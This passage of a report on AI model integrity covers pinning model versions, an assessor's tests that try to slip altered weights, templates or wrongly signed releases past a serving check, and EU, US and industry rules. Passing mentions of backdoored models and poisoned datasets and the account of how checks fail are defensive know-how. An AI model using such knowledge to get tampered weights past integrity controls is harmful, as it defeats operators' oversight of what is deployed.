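Every number in that test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model could get nearly full marks by habitually answering "prime" and nearly zero by habitually answering "composite", without any difference in mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of composites, and the drop shrank from 95 points to 33, with scores falling from 84% to 51%. A model would score about 51% by giving the same answer every time, so the result doesn't show how much ability the model had lost.

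Cesarano and Monperrus cite the revised figures as a case with "no version selector to roll back to". That was a fair complaint for people who used the ChatGPT website, but developers who used OpenAI's programming interface (API) could choose either version by its dated name. The study relied on this to compare the two versions.

### Fixing a version at an API provider

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered dated model names that each refer to one version of a model, such as `gpt-4-0613` and `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. OpenAI has also offered undated names that it can move to newer versions. A customer who wants stable behaviour should use a name that the provider promises not to move, and log the model name returned with each answer.

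A dated name is much weaker than a digest, because it is only the provider's promise that the model hasn't changed. It also doesn't prevent changes to the software around the model. The faults of August 2025 were in Anthropic's routing and serving code, so a customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 by date could still have received bad answers. In November 2023, OpenAI added a `system_fingerprint` field to its chat responses to signal changes in the serving set-up. It also added a seed option that makes the same request more likely to get the same answer, but doesn't guarantee it. A customer can use a changed fingerprint to decide when to rerun tests, but not to find out what changed.

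Providers also retire old versions, so customers can no longer repeat earlier comparisons. Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts under which the provider commits cryptographically to a snapshot of everything it serves. Until providers agree to that, customers can run a fixed set of questions every day and save the answers as a baseline. About 110 questions would be enough to detect a 10-point drop, but detecting a 3-point drop, the size Anthropic found in Claude Code, would take about 600. Customers who need to restore an old version years later should use open weights and keep their own copy.

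## Judge whether the requirements are met

An assessor learns more from trying to make a deployment fail than from reading its security policy. Even if the policy is accurate, the server may load an altered file because someone forgot a label or restarts skip the check. The tests below need a staging copy of the production system and one release that the operator has approved.

### Eight tests and their expected results

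The assessor should first load the approved release unchanged and confirm that it responds. Otherwise, a server that rejects every model would pass the first six tests.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change one byte of a weight file | The server refuses to start, and the log names the file | Nothing hashes the weights after they arrive |
| Change one character of the prompt template | The same refusal | The manifest covers only the weights |
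| Delete the signature | Refusal | The policy checks only the signatures it finds |
| Offer an older version with its valid signature | Refusal | The policy accepts any release from the right signer |
| Sign the release with an unapproved account | Refusal, although the signature is mathematically valid | The policy doesn't name a signer |
| Alter a file on the server's disk, then restart without a new download | Refusal | The check runs only after a download |
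| Name every ancestor of a running model | A digest for each one, and "unknown" where the history stops | Nobody recorded a step |
| List every deployment that used a given dataset | All of them, including retired systems | A record in the middle of the chain is missing |

A server can refuse an altered file even if nothing checks digests, for example because a damaged safetensors header crashes the loader. The assessor should change a byte well inside the weights, where the loader would accept it, and read the log to confirm that the digest check caused the refusal. The wrong-signer test works best with a colleague's genuine account at the same login provider, because it shows whether the policy requires a particular signer or just a particular provider.

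An operator who pins a digest and ignores signatures will fail the deleted-signature and wrong-signer tests. The right files still run, since every byte matches the pinned digest. The assessor can accept these failures if the operator chose this setup deliberately and keeps another record of who approved the digest.

The assessor needs to know some of the answers to the two tests of history in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to get a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs and deployment pipelines. The assessor should then pick a model from a running machine, not from the inventory, and ask which earlier models it was derived from.

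The publisher's name doesn't establish where a model came from. Chang and colleagues use the term "provenance entanglement" for models whose lineage crosses company and national boundaries even when the release label suggests otherwise. The assessor should also repeat one conversion using the records, because a complete list can still contain false entries.

To test the dataset search, the assessor can have one team train small models on a marked dataset and deploy them in staging, then ask another team to find them. If the company's records miss one deployment in ten, a single planted deployment has only a 10% chance of exposing a gap, and 29 are needed for a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The planted models should be linked to the dataset in different ways, such as through a merge or a quantized copy.

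This test works only inside one organisation. OpenAI can't list the servers that run its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that decentralised release makes a model's spread and use harder to track. An open-weight developer can at most publish the digests of affected releases, so that operators can search their own records.

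### Failures that should block a release

Any unexplained failure in the first six tests should block the release, because unapproved files could be used to answer users. A difference between the root hash in the safety results and the one on the server should also block it, even if the server runs a quantized copy of the tested model.

Gaps in a model's history need more judgement. If the company has no record of a step it carried out itself, it should hold the release, because the gap may hide a change that nobody approved. If an outside developer never published its model's history, waiting won't produce one, so the company can accept the risk of using the model without it if a named person signs for that risk and sets a date to review it.

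If the dataset search misses a deployment, the company should not release more models trained on data that someone may later withdraw, such as personal records, until it fixes the search. For other data, a deadline for the fix is probably enough.

For every test, the assessor should keep:

- the root hash of the approved release and the digest of the altered file
- the policy in force, and the version and digest of the verification program
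- the server's log, with the reason for the refusal
- the date, the result and the assessor's signature.

The operator should rerun the first six tests automatically whenever the serving software changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue calls for independent assessments at least once a year, but with only annual assessments, an update that turns off a check could go unnoticed for months.

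### What laws and standards require

Several official and industry texts deal with these properties, but few are binding. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in Europe. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) to show that they comply with other parts of the AI Act. In the United States, NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) recommends secure development practices for AI models.

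| Text | Operative words | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | Binding for high-risk systems | Event logging |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use" | Binding for high-risk systems | Security in general |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Products shall "protect the integrity of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data" | Binding from December 11, 2027 | File integrity |
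| EU code of practice | Signatories "will ensure" that documentation is "protected from unintended alterations" | Voluntary | Integrity of documents |
| NIST SP 800-218A | "Generate and provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" | Voluntary | File integrity |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Auditors verify that model artifacts are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment" | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | File integrity |

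The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law changing the dates for high-risk systems took effect on July 27, 2026. Articles 12 and 15 now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

Only the voluntary texts name methods. The binding provisions in the table describe results, and none mentions a signature or a digest of the weights. An operator could probably argue that strict access controls satisfy Article 15 without either, but would have trouble showing resilience against a swapped weight file without being able to detect the swap.

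Article 12 of the AI Act covers logging events, so a company could log every request and still not record which weights answered it. The article requires logs that help to identify a "substantial modification" of the system, which is a good reason to include version digests, but it doesn't list them. The Act also lets companies delete these logs after six months in many cases, which is too soon if someone discovers a backdoor a year later. Version records are small enough to keep for as long as the model runs and several years afterwards.

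The Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than Article 15 for files, because its integrity rule covers programs and configuration and so fits a changed prompt template better. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. But the Act generally doesn't cover a model that people use only through a website, and it is less clear whether bare weights count as software.

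The code of practice comes closest to requiring a digest. Its documentation form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, with a hash as an example for models distributed as files. For an online service, the example is a web address, which identifies the service but not the weights behind it. Developers have to provide this evidence only "where available". Another entry covers the names and versions of any general-purpose models that the developer modified, but not their digests.

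Most people who alter models have no such duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning use far less. ProjectDiscovery's $8 backdoor would have fallen well below that threshold, so the law requires the fewest records at a stage where tampering is cheap.

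NIST goes further by recommending hashes or signatures for a model's components and documentation as well as its weights. It also advises users to verify the integrity and provenance of models they acquire, and recommends tracking a model's derivatives. These recommendations match both requirements well, but a company can ignore them unless a customer or agency writes them into a contract. SLSA's build levels and the G7 inventory guidance are voluntary in the same way.

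The Cloud Security Alliance's control on development also leaves a gap, because it requires only a secure process. The line about signing appears in the guidance to auditors, who may adapt their procedures, and code-to-model lineage appears there as an example of good practice. A buyer who wants signed weights should therefore put the line about signing in the contract, instead of asking for compliance with the catalogue, and name the acceptable signer there.

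### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

Microsoft announced a joint paper with NVIDIA on October 16, 2026, in Michael Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The joint paper gives companies a shared list of risks, evaluations and controls for open-weight models. It is guidance with no legal force.

Its main advice on integrity is to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Help Net Security quotes the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." This order also saves work, because a team that tests first and later finds it had an altered copy has to test again, and it can't use the developer's published results in the meantime.

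A signature cannot fully "establish provenance," though. Help Net Security describes the purpose of signing as confirming that the file received matches the one originally published. This verifies the file's integrity in transit but does not document the model's history.

The paper's treatment of unsigned models is sensible, because refusing them all would rule out much of what is on public hubs. But recording a missing signature as an open risk could easily become a formality, so the entry in the risk register should include an owner, a review date, and the measures that limit the damage, such as a pinned digest and a server with no access to credentials. The company can then test the files and sign them in its own name. This lets its servers keep refusing anything unsigned, and doesn't imply that the original publisher vouched for the files.

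Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for new variants of a model and for changes to the repositories that distribute it. An operator who pins digests could otherwise miss both.

The follow-up work is mostly about model behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and reducing model risks, on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has built NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks into its safety index. Model Risk Bench also includes further training to correct a model's weaknesses. A corrected model needs its own signature and tests.

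### Developers' commitments on tested and deployed models

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which state when they will test a model and what they will do about dangerous results. They also publish system cards, which report the results for one model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to promise in their frameworks to prove that the deployed weights are the ones they tested.

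Some system cards do identify the checkpoints tested. OpenAI's card for o3-mini (2025) distinguishes the launched model from a near-final checkpoint used for red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) and for two persuasion tests. OpenAI judged those results still valid after small later improvements. The card also warns that performance in production may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) describes tests on several snapshots from training as well as on release candidates.

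This is useful disclosure, but readers have to trust the developer about which checkpoint it deployed. The two versions of Mythos Preview show how soon a shared name causes confusion. An earlier case came in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and it came second. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. A digest published beside the first score would have let anyone with the public files see that Meta had entered a different model.

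The developer of a closed model could promise to publish a digest with each score and confirm the digest through remote attestation. This would reveal how often the developer changes the model. Some companies may prefer to hide that, but customers have a strong claim to know it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't require developers to prove that the weights they deploy match the ones they tested, but a developer that committed to this in its framework would be legally required to do it.

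### The dispute over disclosure

Developers have reasons to keep training records private. A list of datasets shows competitors how a company built its model. It may also give a copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit, and a signature on the list would strengthen that evidence. Small publishers object that nobody pays them to write documentation.

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions. A party at any stage can introduce a harmful behaviour, and without records, investigators will find it hard to establish who is accountable. An operator who learns that a dataset was poisoned also needs records to determine within days whether to shut a system down.

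The conflict is narrower than it first appears, because the most useful claims reveal little.

| Signed claim | What it gives away | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash of the release | Nothing about how anyone made it | Everyone who runs the model |
| Recipe for a conversion | Almost nothing | Anyone who wants to repeat it |
| Digests of the parent models | Reliance on another developer's work | Operators, when a parent has a fault |
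| Whether training used one named dataset | One fact about the training | Investigators, after a withdrawal |
| Full list of training data | Commercial choices and possible infringement | Regulators and courts |

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold anything in the first two rows. It is only a slightly better reason to withhold the names of an open-weight model's parent models, since investigators can often identify them from the weights. The serious dispute is about disclosing data, and the minimal signed claims that Cesarano and Monperrus propose would help most there.

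A developer making a minimal claim may lie, but a sealed record would make this harder. At release, the developer would hash its full training record together with a random value, so that nobody could guess the contents, and enter the digest in a transparency log. It would keep the record private or leave a copy with a third party. If a regulator or court later demanded the record, they could use the digest to check whether the developer had rewritten it since release. The record could still have been false at release, but the developer would have had to invent the lie before knowing which dataset would cause trouble.

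The AI Act already allows for private disclosure, since authorities must protect trade secrets in the documentation they receive. Private disclosure helps regulators more than operators, who may not hear about a problem until a regulator acts.

Any scheme also has to avoid rewarding developers who keep no records. A developer without records can honestly answer "unknown", while a careful one has to say yes or no. Buyers can correct this by treating "unknown" as "possibly affected" when they decide what to shut down or whom to buy from.

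Automation can save small publishers work, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. NVIDIA offers a tool that reads a model's repository and drafts its documentation, usually in under a minute. An AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post gives its accuracy as 76% on other developers' models, falling to 28% where documentation is absent. Signing a draft that is mostly wrong would do more harm than leaving the fields blank.

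A small publisher should therefore start with claims that software can record exactly, such as file digests, the parent model's digest and the conversion recipe. Hubs could fill in some of these at upload. The rest would probably take someone who quantizes models a few minutes per release, which is fair to ask when thousands of people run their files.

Secret weights that leave the developer's servers need a different compromise. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The developer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the customer's hardware proves that it meets the agreed conditions. The developer can withdraw access later. If the key service logs each request, the developer would also have a list of the machines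 that opened the model, which open-weight developers lack.

The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on Intel and AMD servers, but the 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. The tests check the program's logic, but a company that passes them still has to test its own hardware. Like remote attestation in general, the standard is vulnerable to stolen hardware keys. Because the proof covers only where the weights run, the customer would still have to ask the developer how it trained them.
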